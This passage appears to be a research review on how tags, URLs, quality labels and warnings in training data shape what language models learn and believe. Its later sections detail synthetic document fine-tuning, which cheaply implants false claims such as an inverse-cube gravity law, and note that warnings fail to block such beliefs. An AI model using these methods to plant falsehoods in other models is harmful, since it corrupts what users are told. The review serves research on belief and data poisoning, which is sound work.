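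The batch-size prediction did better, since the tag effect faded as batches grew. But accuracy also fell for every group of aliases. A model that learns less from all definitions can show less of a difference between them, so the authors do not treat this as conclusive. They think gradient alignment is probably part of the mechanism and say it is unclear whether the bias described by Smith and colleagues produces it.

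### Storing everything and looking up half

Under the selective retrieval explanation, a model stores facts in its parameters and looks them up when it answers. In the first stage, the model would store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways, since the tags are different strings. Only reliable-tag definitions help with the training questions, so the model would learn to look up mainly those. In the second stage, the model would store each new definition with older ones that had the same tag, and it would still seldom look up the half with the unreliable tag.

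Other research shows that a model can store information it cannot use. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on invented biographies predicted the first token of each fact with over 99 per cent accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they scored close to zero on questions about the other half. Varying how the biographies presented the facts during pretraining largely fixed this. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theory of such failures for a very small model. In this model, fine-tuning does not have to revisit every stored fact, but it has to cover enough of the forms in which pretraining expressed them. The model may be unable to retrieve facts expressed in other forms. A model could therefore plausibly learn to retrieve one class of stored facts and not another. However, both papers study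 facts stored before the model learned to answer questions, whereas the second-stage definitions came afterwards.

If what the model looks up depends on a definition's tag, some trace of the tag should be present while it answers. The team searched for this trace with linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They gave a first-stage model questions about aliases and trained probes to predict whether an alias had a definition and which tag the definition carried. They tested the probes on aliases not used to train them.

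The probes failed at both tasks when the order was tag, alias, name, which is the standard order, but succeeded at both when it was alias, tag, name. The tag effect occurs in both orders, so it doesn't seem to depend on a readable trace of the tag. In their July 2024 thread, Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that selective retrieval is "wrong / incomplete as stated".

The two orders plausibly give different results because a model that reads the alias first has to predict the tag from it, so training directly rewards a link from alias to tag. When the tag comes first, training does not reward that link. The successful probes may therefore have detected a by-product of predicting the tag, which the model need not use when it answers questions about the person.

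A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful intervention on the model would be, because the tag could be present in a form that no weighted sum can read, or in a place the probes missed. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) gives some idea of where to look. The researchers ran each model with its fine-tuned weights at some positions in the sentence and its original weights at the rest. Fine-tuned weights at the first named entity and the last token were enough to recover the fine-tuned facts, while using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero in every model.

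There is also evidence that linear probes are a fair test. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model can only recall from facts that it also uses to draw further inferences. Before fine-tuning, how well a linear method could read a fact was a better predictor of its later use than recall was. If the same holds for tags, a tag that no linear probe can read is less likely to influence answers. In the experiment on training order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also successfully used probes to tell when a model had learned about similar aliases. But probes were only about 60 per cent accurate at telling in which stage the model had seen a particular question, and this signal vanished after further mixed training. A tag is likewise a detail of one text, so it may leave a weaker signal than facts about the alias in general.

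The authors suggest a revised version in which the model retrieves information only from where reliable-tag definitions are stored. For any other alias it would retrieve noise, without having to determine which tag the definition had. That would explain why the probes couldn't read the tag. It doesn't explain as well why they couldn't tell defined aliases from undefined ones, because retrieving a name should look different inside the model from retrieving noise. The probes also covered only first-stage aliases, and nobody has reported the same test on aliases like bgn and qwe.

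### Tags that mean "is" and "is not"

The simplest interpretation is that the model learned in the first stage that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". In the second stage it learned, in effect, that "bgn is Charles Darwin" and "qwe isn't Marie Curie", and it answered questions accordingly.

However, a model could know these meanings and still learn equally from both lines. Training on the line about qwe raises the probability of "Marie Curie" after the tag and the alias, just as training on the other line raises the probability of "Charles Darwin". The test questions contain no tag, so the meaning can affect the answers only if it has already changed what the model learned from the line. An explanation must account for that change, which nothing in the loss rewards, because the second stage contains no questions about the new aliases. The authors find the reading insightful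 but say it would not have let them predict the result in advance.

The control with the real words "is" and "is not" only partly fits this reading, because it reproduced the gap on names but not on attributes. If meaning were enough, familiar words should have worked at least as well as random strings. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because these models skipped the first stage, so they had no practice going from an alias to a person and then to a fact about that person, which the attribute questions require. A fairer control would keep the first stage, with its true and false definitions, and use the real words there too.

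Later evidence from longer texts is less favourable to this explanation. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. The warnings were in plain English, so even a tag whose meaning the model already knows may not have the intended effect on what it learns.

### Training a model to learn from one step

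Researchers have also deliberately built models whose earlier training determines how much they learn from a later text. The tag experiment seems to have produced the same effect by accident. The deliberate work can't show what happened in that experiment, but it shows that a gradient step can have this effect from a suitable starting point.

Without such preparation, a few gradient steps may teach a model little of a text's content. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) let models of up to 27 billion parameters take one gradient step on every 128 tokens as they read a document. In several models, the loss on the rest of the document fell by 5 to 8 per cent because they had picked up its style and vocabulary. But removing the document from the prompt made the models less accurate on questions about it, and the steps recovered none of that accuracy. The steps changed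 only some weights in the last quarter of each network, so larger updates might still teach content.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, trained a model so that one gradient step on a text would have the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. Take the text "Bob works at Best Buy" and the question of whether Bob works at an electronics store. Their procedure repeats four operations:

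1. The original model answers the question with the text in its prompt, and its probabilities become the target.
2. The model in training takes one ordinary gradient step on the text alone.
3. The updated model answers the question without the text.
4. The procedure adjusts the parameters from before the step so that the updated model's probabilities come closer to the target.

An extra term in the loss preserves general language ability. As in MAML, the procedure changes the model's initial weights so that the inner gradient step becomes more useful.

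The researchers used Llama 3.2 1B. They also tried a version with correct answers as the target, which gave almost the same results. The table shows that version's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and on predicting how Wikipedia text continues (WikiText).

| Setting | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| One step, before the special training | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One step, after the special training | 58.6% | 37.2% |
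| Text in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |

The training closed a little over a quarter of the gap on SQuAD and more than half on WikiText. It also improved accuracy on reversed facts, which ordinary fine-tuning handles badly, though by less than on facts in the order the model had read them. To check that the model was using the passage, the team had it take its step on an unrelated passage instead. SQuAD accuracy fell to 29.7 per cent, below the 35.2 per cent that the base model reached with no passage.

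The change to the starting point could be very simple. The team restricted it to rank one, so the change to each weight matrix was the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. After one step, the model scored 59.4 per cent on SQuAD, as good as with unrestricted changes. If such a simple change can alter how much a model learns from a passage, it is less surprising that 20 passes over tagged definitions could too.

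However, the ability was narrow. After the model had trained on WikiText, a training step on a SQuAD passage gave almost no extra benefit (47.8 per cent against 47.3). When the model learned from 16 passages at once, it did worse than an untreated model, unless its special training had also used several passages at a time.

*Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its system, ReGrad, computes and stores a gradient for every document in a collection. For each question, it applies the gradients of the three most relevant documents to the model, then removes them after the model answers. Ordinary gradients made the answers worse than using no documents, but the gradients helped after MAML-style training. The 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 64.4 across nine tests in general knowledge, law and medicine, compared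 with 58.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same kinds of question without documents.

Gradients from randomly chosen documents gave only a small improvement, so most of the benefit came from the documents' content. Here too, the learning transferred poorly. When a 3-billion-parameter model was prepared on general questions, its score on them rose from 25.4 to 46.1, but its score on medical questions fell from 59.7 to 45.5. Training on medical questions as well prevented this drop.

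These experiments make gradient alignment a more credible mechanism because they show that training can change what a model learns from one training step on a text. But both experiments directly rewarded the measured result of that step. The tag experiment had no such reward, and none of this later work tested tags.

### Evidence that could decide the matter

After two-stage training, the never-seen tag did better than the reliable one on direct questions, which is a problem for all three explanations. If the model had learned to treat the reliable tag as "is", a meaningless string should not work better. Nor should definitions with the new tag be easier to retrieve if the model retrieves only from where reliable-tag definitions are stored. Gradient alignment could explain the result if the new tag's definitions had even larger dot products, but the published measurements cover only the two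 tags from the first stage, and the theory gives no reason to expect larger values for a new tag.

The two explanations have different practical consequences. Suppose a developer marks a set of conspiracy pages with an unreliable tag. Under gradient alignment, less of their content becomes available for answering questions in the first place. Under selective retrieval, the content is stored in the parameters but the model doesn't retrieve it, so later fine-tuning that changes how the model answers could bring it back. One could test this by training a model on definitions of new aliases with the unreliable tag, then fine-tuning it to answer questions about some of those aliases. If it then answered well about the rest, their definitions must already have been stored.

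A formula from Smith and colleagues, in which the disagreement penalty depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, suggests a test of the other main explanation. If that explanation is right, raising both by the same factor should preserve the tag effect, up to the point where the approximation fails. Alternatively, one could train with very large batches, where the effect disappears, and add the penalty to the loss by hand. If the gap between the tags returned, the bias of small-batch training would be a likely cause. If overall accuracy recovered but the gap did not return, something else would have to explain the gap.

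## Source labels in pretraining

The alias experiment used random tags on a few thousand one-line definitions. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and developers have labelled it with web addresses, quality scores and descriptions of the source. Such labels could have three effects:

- Faster learning: the model reaches a given level of skill or knowledge after less training.
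- Steerable output: the model answers differently when a user adds a label to the prompt.
- Different beliefs: the model treats claims from some sources as true more readily than claims from others, even when the prompt contains no label.

Someone who wants to control what a model internalises needs different beliefs. Most experiments have measured faster learning or steerable output.

### Useful facts among junk

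In a 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Because they had chosen the facts at random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must store to predict them as well as it did. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each person appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each person appeared 100 times.

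They then mixed these biographies with junk. Only one eighth of the training tokens described the original people, each of whom still appeared 100 times. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, who each appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. In one setting, the model stored 20 times less about the original people than it had without the junk. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would be a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. Longer training only partly made up for this. Even when each original person appeared 1,000 times, the model stored 1.3 times less than it had after 100 appearances without junk.

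Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss in knowledge capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold, although the model was never told what the token meant. With 300 exposures per person instead of 100, the loss disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the address wikipedia.org at the top of an encyclopedia page, and conclude that models can detect which sites are rich in knowledge and "prioritize learning from them".

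This looks like learned data-weighting, because the token changed how much the model stored from the same biographies. But the experiment measured stored knowledge, not belief, and the junk was not false. It differed from the useful text only in how rarely each person reappeared. When the junk instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm, even without a token. Storing marked text was therefore useful because the facts in it recurred, whether or not they were accurate. A falsehood repeated on hundreds of pages would have counted as useful data. In the alias experiment, by contrast, the tags separated definitions that agreed with other training data from definitions that contradicted them.

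### Web addresses before every page

Gao and colleagues tried the idea on real web text, using a method they call MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". In the conditioning phase, the first 90 per cent of pretraining, a web address precedes each document. In the cooldown, the last 10 per cent, the model trains on documents without addresses, continuing the same learning-rate schedule.

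The cooldown, a final phase of pretraining without addresses, matters because people usually ask questions without giving an address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model that saw addresses throughout pretraining averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7. The MeCo model reached that score after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion.

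The gains varied with model size. The table also gives scores on one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers based on common misconceptions.

| Parameters | Average, ordinary | Average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
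| 8 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The average scores are evidence of faster learning, though the gains are small and each comes from a single run. When the team repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run on different data, the average varied by only about 0.1, but complete runs might differ more from each other. The MeCo model was no better at predicting unseen text, so the faster learning appeared only in the test scores.

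TruthfulQA comes closest to testing beliefs, because the prompts contained no addresses and a model that gave more weight to better sources should repeat fewer misconceptions. The score rose at 1.6 billion parameters but fell at the other three sizes, so these results don't show that addresses teach a model to give reliable sites more weight.

To test whether the meaning of the addresses mattered, the team replaced each one with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page began with the same string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7, so the addresses don't need to be meaningful, just as random tags were enough in the alias experiment. The team concludes that labels help by grouping documents together. Labels with only the ending of the address, such as "org", worked less well. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked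 almost as well as addresses, averaging 56.6.

The scrambled addresses don't rule out learned trust, because a model could still learn that pages beginning with one particular string tend to be accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise what it learns better, without learning which groups are good. The success of topic labels fits the second explanation somewhat better, since a page's topic is weak evidence of its accuracy.

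It was easier to show that the model's output could be steered. Putting Wikipedia's web address before the prompt made the 1.6-billion-parameter model's text much less toxic. It also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, but by less.

### Which labels speed up learning

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of document label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. Nine tenths of the documents had labels, and unlabelled documents were mixed in throughout training. When the labels were full web addresses, the model performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without labels did after 100 billion. Quality scores and broad topic labels brought no such gain.

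Topic labels gave users some control over the model's answers, even though they did not make it learn faster. When the team added a suitable topic label to the test questions, the average score of the model trained with such labels rose from 46.7 to 47.5.

The same team could not reproduce MeCo's gain. With five worked examples in the prompt, their version scored 46.7, the same score as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the model or the test software may be responsible.

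*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same set-up, found that quality scores had failed because they were too coarse. The original scores were whole numbers, and the data set kept only pages with a score of 3 or more, so the label divided the data into only three groups. Multiplying the classifier's raw score by ten before rounding made the groups much finer. With these labels, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. The table gives average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

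| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 47.3 |

A label placed after the text, like the tag at the end of an alias definition, can affect what the model learns only through the model's prediction of that label, so the team trained the model to predict it. Labels with three broad quality levels then became useful, presumably because the model had to judge the page's quality from its text.

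Several results count against the idea that these gains come from trust in good sources. Fine topic labels helped as much as fine quality scores, and giving the model both an address and a fine quality score ended up no better than giving it neither. Putting the same five new, meaningless tokens before every document raised the average to 47.1. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the page, so it had built its own quality signal from the text. Part of the fall in training loss with full addresses came from the end of the address, which often summarises the page and so reveals some of its words.

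All these results are about how fast models improve on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The quality scores measure educational value, not accuracy, and neither paper tested whether the models believed claims from high-scoring pages more than claims from low-scoring ones.

### When labels make a model worse

Labels can also do harm. In Fan and colleagues' first comparison, web addresses raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it contained none. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation from a study of artificial languages.

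The researchers generated sentences from grammars with five levels of rules. Each level had two possible sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A label before a sentence showed which set was used at one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sentences had labels, and the rest had blanks in their place. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically.

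Given five symbols, models trained without labels succeeded 81 per cent of the time, while those trained with three-level labels succeeded 7 per cent of the time and those trained with full labels never did. One-level labels made almost no difference. Given ten symbols, models with three-level labels reached 88 per cent, slightly above the 83 per cent for models without labels. Models with full labels reached 74 per cent with ten symbols and had caught up by 25.

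A short formula helps to explain this. Let f be the source of a text, which here is the grammar. Without a label, a model has to allow for every possible source:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

The sum runs over all values of f. The first factor is the prediction for a known source, and the second is the probability that the text comes from that source. Training with labels gives the model practice at the first factor but not the second, because the label already identifies the source. The model can still recognise the source from a long prompt and benefit from its better predictions, but it can't do this with a short prompt. Probes of the models' internal activity supported this account. After five symbols, the probes could barely read the grammar in models trained with three or five levels of labels, but they could read it in models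 trained without labels.

The grammar study measured output, and its languages contain no facts, so it provides no evidence about beliefs. It does show a weakness in using labels to control beliefs. People often ask short questions without naming a source, and a model that has relied on labels during training may then be unable to infer much about which kind of source to imitate. MeCo's label-free final phase reduces this problem, but Gao and colleagues' comparison by model size used five worked examples in every prompt, so its gains don't measure how well MeCo works on short questions alone.

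### Labels that describe the source

Unlike the labels described so far, those in *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) explicitly identify the kind of source a page comes from. A 4-billion-parameter model read each page and its address, then labelled the type of source, the type of content and how long the information should stay valid. A physics reference might begin "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". Li, Cai and Shen then continued training a finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 8 billion tokens of labelled web text.

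The reported gain on TruthfulQA is large, but it depended on the label in the prompt. The model scored 36.61 without a label, 34.75 with a label for an opinion on x.com, and 40.39 with a label for an official page of frequently asked questions. The parameters were the same each time, so the range of more than five points shows that the labels steered the model's output. The model had learned how different sources tend to answer such questions. The effect cannot be attributed to the type of source alone, because the labels also changed the type of content and its stability, and a page of questions and answers resembles the test itself.

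Detecting different beliefs requires comparing the scores without labels. KoCo scored 36.61, and the original MeCo model scored 36.33. Continuing the MeCo model's training on the same text without labels lowered its score to 35.24, so in the fairest comparison the labels raised the score by 1.37 points. However, KoCo still scored 36.32 when trained without the source label, and 37.87 when trained without the stability label. If the model had come to believe reliable sources more, leaving out the source label should have lowered the score by more than 0.29 points.

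Li and colleagues also found that factual and opinion-based statements formed separate clusters in the model's internal activity, but were mixed together in an ordinary model's. They take this as a sign that the model encodes different types of knowledge differently. However, the comparison used 20 statements of each kind, and facts and opinions usually differ in style as well as reliability, so the clusters may only reflect the difference in style.

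Source labels are also in use at full scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that the company StepFun pretrained on 17.6 trillion tokens of text. The developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source before the documents. At first the model also learned to predict these labels, but later in training the developers left them out of the loss. This combines the two roles that Fan's team tested separately, predicting a label from a text and predicting a text from its label. It shows that at least one developer thought the labels worth having in a large model, but not whether the model came to trust some sources more than others.

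### From good and bad tokens to a separate channel

Labels can also record a judgement about each sentence. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in a pretraining set for toxicity. They put a "good" token before sentences with toxicity below a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained a 124-million-parameter model on all of it. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" token.

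This method, called conditional training, lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Conditional training worked better than pretraining normally and adding the tokens only in a later stage, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one on other tasks. Filtering out the bad text can weaken a model, but conditional training avoids this because the model still learns from every sentence.

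For the same reason, the result is evidence only that the model's output can be steered. The loss gave toxic sentences the same weight as others, and the aim was for the model to learn from them without imitating them. If a developer marked false claims as "bad" in this way, the model might avoid repeating them after a "good" token but still have absorbed them as fully as true ones. The toxicity scores also don't show what the model would answer without either token.

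The rest of the text can also counteract a token in the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the formula above, using Wikipedia and Reddit as the two possible sources. In an ordinary model, whoever writes the context controls p(f | text so far), so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can push the model towards writing like Reddit. The researchers therefore built Mancelle-3B, a model with a separate channel for control signals.

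The team cut the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens and ran each one through an existing Google model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They filtered and grouped these into 844 features with plain descriptions. For each segment, Mancelle-3B's encoder receives a list of features that are present and others that are absent, and its decoder uses this information to predict the text. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so words in the prompt can't directly change the control signal. The team also spliced unrelated segments together, which made the earlier text less useful for prediction and the features more useful. In ordinary use, the model predicts the next segment's features itself, and a user can override them.

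To test the channel, the researchers steered Mancelle-3B towards a concept and let an automated attacker add text to the prompt to remove that concept from the output. The model kept 92 per cent of its original score for expressing the concept. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by instructions in the prompt, kept 26 and 19 per cent. Those models differ from Mancelle-3B in many ways. A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison, because the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter version and a conventional model on the same data. After the attacks, the version with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, and the conventional model scored at most 0.83.

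The separation has limits. An attacker who could write directly into Mancelle-3B's internal layers removed most of the steering. The text might also influence the features the model predicts for itself, although Castillo and colleagues expect this would require access to the model's internals. Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than a comparable older model on most of the standard tests they list, which they attribute to repeating the training data nearly ten times.

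More importantly for beliefs, the control signal comes from the text itself and describes its topic and style. Two encyclopedia entries that give different birthplaces for the same person could have almost identical signals, even if only one is right. A developer can use the signal to make the model write like an encyclopedia, but the experiments don't test whether it also changes which birthplace the model learns.

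## Warnings and signs of credibility that models largely ignore in training

The pretraining studies left open whether a label changes which claims a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) tested belief directly by training a large model on thousands of documents that all assumed the same false claim, and varying how credible the documents looked. The model believed the claim about equally whether the documents cited famous institutions or none. For most claims, this held even when every document began with a warning that the claim was false. These results are the main evidence that steering a model with source labels is harder than the random-tag experiment suggests.

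### Implanting a claim with generated documents

The team used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model further on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised them once.

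This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens on a single claim, for about $80. The team mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to predict the text. They did this separately for each of 24 false claims, which fell into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
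| After the cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

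Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, the model answered most direct questions in line with the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to a claim before training accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well SDF implanted different claims.

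### The three parts of belief depth

A model could learn to recite "450°F" without using it for anything. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. It has three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. The team asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
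- Robustness: the belief survives scrutiny. The team told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
- Internal representation: the model's internal activity treats the claim like a true statement, as measured by linear probes.

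SDF did well on generality and robustness for most claims, but belief in egregious claims was fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Stating a claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, worked less well because the model used the claim in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce belief in implanted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering.

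Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate them. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Separating the claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false ones, because the generated documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, and a probe could detect that difference.

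Other researchers doubt that any such battery of tests can settle what a model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted belief may still be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. The gravity result clearly depends on context in this way. Any claim that a label changes what a model believes therefore has to specify which kind of question shows the change.

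### Famous names, invented names and no names

The random-tag experiment led Slocum and colleagues to ask whether models learn more from documents that look trustworthy. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, revise the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. The first version replaced the people and institutions with famous real ones, the second replaced them with believable invented ones, the third removed all names and affiliations, and the fourth replaced technical language with lay language.

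The three versions that differed only in names and institutions produced about the same level of belief. Lay language lowered belief on some measures, especially when the model had to choose which of two detailed descriptions, one of the true world and one of the false, was more likely. But these descriptions were highly technical, so documents in lay language prepared the model less well for that test. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the drop may have nothing to do with authority.

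The content of the documents mattered much more. The team started with a poor set that had contradictions, vague passages and unfilled placeholders for names, then corrected one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each raised belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic raised it much less. The team also made the documents more varied by generating the same number from a larger set of prompts. This barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the claim much more in indirect tasks.

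This is good evidence that citing a famous institution does not, by itself, make a model absorb more from a page. It is weaker evidence about what happens when sources disagree, because all the documents in each run had the same level of credibility and supported the same claim. The model never had to choose between a university and an anonymous blog. In the TechNews experiment by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, the sources did disagree, and the model learned to follow the more accurate one.

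### Warnings that a document is false

An explicit warning is a much stronger signal than a missing affiliation. The team put one at the top of every generated document, stating that someone had "inserted [it] into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version summarised the false account and identified its errors. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. A more eye-catching warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

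The model could understand these warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most claims as highly synthetic, yet it came to believe the claims when trained on them. Training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing SDF, before using SDF to implant the claims, didn't weaken its belief either.

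The training loss suggests why a warning might fail. After the warning, the document still gives 450°F as the baking temperature, and the model lowers its loss by making those words more probable. The loss does not require the model to confine this change to texts with warnings. *Negation Neglect*, by Mayne and colleagues, reports the same failure. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will learn from a warning as a human reader would, even when the model can explain what the warning means.

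### Chats that tell the model to pretend

One change did keep the model from believing the false claims. Instead of documents, the team trained it on chats in which an assistant's answers assumed a claim was true. Each chat began with a system prompt that gave the false account, labelled it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the team removed this prompt after training, the model did not believe the claim, however plausible it was.

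The chat format alone can't explain this, because chats without such an instruction could implant a claim as well as documents did, provided that the team trained the model on both sides of the conversation. Adding a warning to the chats without the instruction reduced belief only in egregious claims. A similar instruction placed above documents did not block belief completely, though it prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered scores when the model compared the true and false accounts.

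Slocum and colleagues suggest that when the model is role-playing, training changes a part of the model used for playing roles and leaves its ordinary, truthful answers alone. A disclaimer doesn't put the model into a role, so training changes its ordinary answers. The pattern across these tests fits that explanation, but the team did not look inside the model for a separate role-playing part or measure where the updates went.

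The result may also have a more mundane explanation, which is that the instruction to pretend that cakes need 450°F left the model little to learn. In a separate test, the instruction alone made a model answer direct questions in line with the false claim before any further training. The training answers may therefore have already been probable, which would make their loss low and perhaps their gradients small. The longer disclaimer is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it also summarised the claim in advance but did not prevent belief. However, it did not ask the model to go along with the claim.

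A further control could help decide between the two explanations. The system prompt would present the false account as true, with no mention of pretending, and the team would again remove it after training. If role-play protects the model, it should now come to believe the account, because it is answering in its ordinary role. If the model is protected because the prompt already makes the answers predictable, it should still not believe the account. The same question arises for prompts that developers add during training to stop a model from internalising unwanted traits.

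### A prefix that controls how often the model mentions a claim

As a side effect, SDF makes the model bring up the implanted claim where it isn't relevant. One claim overstated the trial results of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and how easily it was approved. A model trained on this claim could mention the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

To reduce such mentions, Slocum and colleagues put the string DOCTAG at the start of each generated document and masked it from the loss, so the model saw the string but did not learn to produce it. Combined with the ordinary web pages, which had no prefix, this greatly reduced irrelevant mentions. It also left the model almost unable to identify the claim when told that its recent fine-tuning had included something false. Yet the depth of belief changed little, and the team used this version for their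 main results.

The web pages are a likely reason for the difference between mention and belief. They cover thousands of subjects, so they constantly train the model not to expect a text about cakes when the prefix is absent. Few of them state the usual baking temperature, so almost nothing trains the model to return to 350°F without the prefix. The team found that irrelevant mentions rose again when they kept DOCTAG but left out the web pages, which supports the first part of this explanation. They did not test the second part by adding pages without the prefix that state the true temperature.

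The separation is not perfect. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models could recall an implanted fact when asked but did not act on it in other tasks. To make the models use the information more readily, they removed DOCTAG and, in some experiments, the web pages too. They also tried putting their test prompts at the start of the training documents. This was the most effective method, but it worked only for some models and made others much worse chat assistants.

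Their post reports practical experience more than a controlled comparison, but it shows a problem with treating mention and belief as separate. If a model never brings up a claim during a relevant task, the claim can't affect the result, and by the generality measure the belief is shallow. DOCTAG is therefore best described as controlling when a claim comes up. Once the subject comes up, the model answers much as it would have without the prefix.

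### A tag that contains the claim

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a "facts" tag in its prompt, so that researchers would not have to fine-tune a new model for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims. Before each document, they put a tag stating the claim that the document assumed, and they computed the loss only on the document.

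They then put new false claims in the tag and asked questions. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public data sets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

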